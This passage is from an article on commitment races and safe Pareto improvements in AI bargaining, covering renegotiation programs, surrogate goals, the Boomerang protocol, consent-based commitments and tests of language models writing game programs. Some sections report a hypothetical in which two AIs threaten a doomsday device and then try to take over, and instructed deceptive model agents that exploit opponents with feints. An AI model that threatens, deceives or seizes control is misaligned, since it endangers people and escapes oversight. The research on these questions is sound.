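Bob's fallback to a lower demand weakened him because Alice could exploit it. Offering this improvement need not weaken a player in the same way. DiGiovanni points out that a renegotiation program changes its behaviour only if the opponent demands no more from it than the opponent would have demanded from the default, so an opponent who raises its demand loses the chance to renegotiate. The new outcome also need not involve lower demands, as the lottery for the territory shows.

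Players may still disagree about which improvement to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. Players have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, since each can adjust her set to get the same result under a different rule.

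Under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players at least the lowest payoff they could each get in an efficient outcome of the game. That payoff is roughly what a player would get by giving in completely. It is 1 in the meeting game and −1 in Chicken, where a crash gives each driver −10.

The guarantee is worth least in games where bargainers clash most often, such as Ellingsen and Miettinen's, because giving in there is nearly as bad as clashing.

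The players don't need correct beliefs about each other's demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues use a weak notion called subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program is the best one given her beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. But they do assume that each player is certain of two things:

- **Renegotiation won't be punished.** If the two programs won't end up renegotiating, the other program treats hers exactly as it would treat her default.
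- **Safe additions won't be punished.** Suppose she adds outcomes to her set that are no worse for her and give the other player no more than he already had, or than his worst efficient payoff if that is higher. He may respond by adding outcomes of the same kind to his own set, but won't make any other change.

The argument for the second assumption is that such an addition gives him nothing to gain by bargaining harder. The players must also choose their programs independently and prefer to renegotiate when they expect it to make no difference to their payoffs. Even then, they may do no better than the guaranteed minimum. Renegotiation reduces the losses from starting out of equilibrium, but it doesn't make the players' original demands compatible.

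### What could rule these improvements out

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. It describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share of those values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then tries to take over without using the device.

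The agenda treats several of the earlier assumptions as open questions. An agent might base its demands on crude information, such as whether the other side uses these improvements at all, and bargain harder against anyone who does. The published method for naming sets of outcomes offers the minimum payoff to any opponent running the same type of program, so an opponent has little to lose by demanding more. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

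Making conflict less harmful can also encourage players to demand more, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. The agenda describes two rules that could prevent this. An agent could make the same demand whether or not its opponent takes part in the improvement. Under a stricter rule, it would make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the opponent wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% with that advance knowledge, follows the first rule but not the second. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter rule is necessary.

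One form of safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal, which an agent gives its successor so that threats will target something the original agent doesn't care about. Suppose the successor also dislikes some harmless event, and gives in to threats of that event as readily as to threats against its real interests. If the harmless event is slightly easier to bring about, an opponent will threaten that instead, and carrying out the threat does no real damage.

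A surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, the agent could set its demands knowing that it had nothing to lose from the threats they provoked. An AI that commits hastily could therefore lose the option. Its developers could also lose it if they forbid the AI to change its values without human approval and a war then leaves nobody to approve the change.

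### A delay before commitments bind

Under a protocol called Boomerang, each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, during which the agent can withdraw it. The protocol needs a system that records when each agent publishes a commitment and enforces it afterwards, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body.

Before the period ends, the agent submits its final decision sealed, so that nobody can read it until later. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent can't make the commitment credible ahead of time. Only the agent that published later can make its final decision depend on what the agent that published earlier decides.

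In the protocol's example, Alice and Bob are playing Chicken, and the tentative period is one minute. One second after the start, Alice commits to going straight. A second later, Bob makes the same commitment without having seen hers. With ordinary commitments, they would now be certain to crash. Under Boomerang, both can see that Alice was first. Bob submits a sealed decision to withdraw if Alice doesn't, and Alice submits a decision to stay committed, so Bob swerves.

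A further rule lets them improve on this outcome if both agree. In this version of the game, Bob loses 20 if he swerves, and Alice gains 10 if she alone goes straight. Bob can offer that, if Alice stops, he will also stop, publicly admit that she is the braver driver, and pay her 1. She then gets 11 and he loses only 1. Alice can make her withdrawal depend on Bob doing what he offered, even though his new commitment becomes final after hers.

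The protocol gives the drivers a visible difference that can determine who yields, which two strangers playing Chicken lack. But Bob could still insist on going straight, hoping to scare Alice or build a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents also still race to publish first, although the protocol is meant to confine the race to the very beginning.

The agents must also be unable to make equally credible commitments elsewhere, which the protocol's designer considers the hardest requirement. An agent could announce its decision publicly and pay a reliable intermediary to seal and submit it, which would make the commitment credible too early. The recorded times also don't determine who is first in logical time. If both drivers had already adopted a policy of never swerving when they joined the system, neither will use the chance to withdraw that the delay gives them.

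### Commitments that need everyone's consent

An agent can't force others to adapt if its commitment binds only when everyone agrees to it. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, tested whether artificial agents could learn to use such commitments. In their Markov Commitment Games, each round has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
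2. Each sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If everyone commits, they must carry out the plan. If anyone refuses, each agent acts freely.

The agents start without knowing what to propose or accept, and learn to increase their own rewards. Their learning method, called differentiable commitment learning, also estimates how each agent's proposals will affect the others' willingness to commit. In one version, agents can see each other's policies during training, and in another they estimate them.

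In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both versions learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation. Without an agreement, the same agents almost always defected. Agents trained separately with a standard method ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments. The new method also led to cooperation in a game where two agents moved along a line and could earn rewards at each other's expense.

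A harder test used a game closer to Chicken. In each round, both players get 0 if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, one gets 2 and the other loses 1. No plan for a single round benefits both, so agents that could commit to only one round at a time would earn nothing. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns. Over 16 rounds, perfect turn-taking would earn each agent 8 before discounting.

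The method also worked in larger groups. In a game where agents decided whether to contribute to a common fund, groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time. Training for this test included a penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than with no agreement.

They introduced the penalty because commitment doesn't solve equilibrium selection. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, since neither player can create an agreement alone. The agents learn to cooperate by training together, so the results don't show that agents that hadn't trained together would start by cooperating. The agents also depend on an environment that enforces every agreement and gives them no other way to bind themselves.

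In Chicken, an agent could still gain by stubbornly going straight whatever happened and refusing every plan that required it to swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Zhu and colleagues' agents protect themselves against an opponent who always proposes defection by rejecting the plan and defecting too. But in Chicken, a driver who responded to a stubborn opponent by going straight would crash, and one who learned to swerve would reward the stubbornness. Requiring consent prevents a race to lock the steering wheel, but agents can still race to become known as stubborn.

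### Tests with language models

Language models can write programs, so researchers can now test conditional commitments without designing every program themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand such programs. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced all meaningful names in the code. Models made more mistakes on strategies that used randomness.

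The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches. Between matches, both copies could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers instructed some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

The deceptive agents wrote the most programs that tried to exploit a weakness, and were the only ones to use feints often. They took some advantage of cooperative opponents but didn't do substantially better than the agents they faced. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time as the agents settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. After the first match, the programs also read the opponent's code less and relied more on the history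 of play.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs of agents that could read each other's code to calculate which types would spread as successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents could both be stable. But in a second game, where players collected coins on a grid and could hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

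These agents could rewrite their programs after every match, so they never had to make a lasting commitment. In every match but the first, they had also seen the opponent's earlier code before choosing. The experiment therefore tests how models use conditional programs once they can learn about one another, but the hardest choice in a commitment race comes before they can do so.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing models on that choice. The agenda proposes looking for models that endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or that don't gather relevant information when they have the time and tools. The plan is to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate decisions to other agents. The group's *Summer Update 2026* says that it has posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments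 that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. The group is also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about such improvements, since an AI that misunderstands them could rule them out by mistake.
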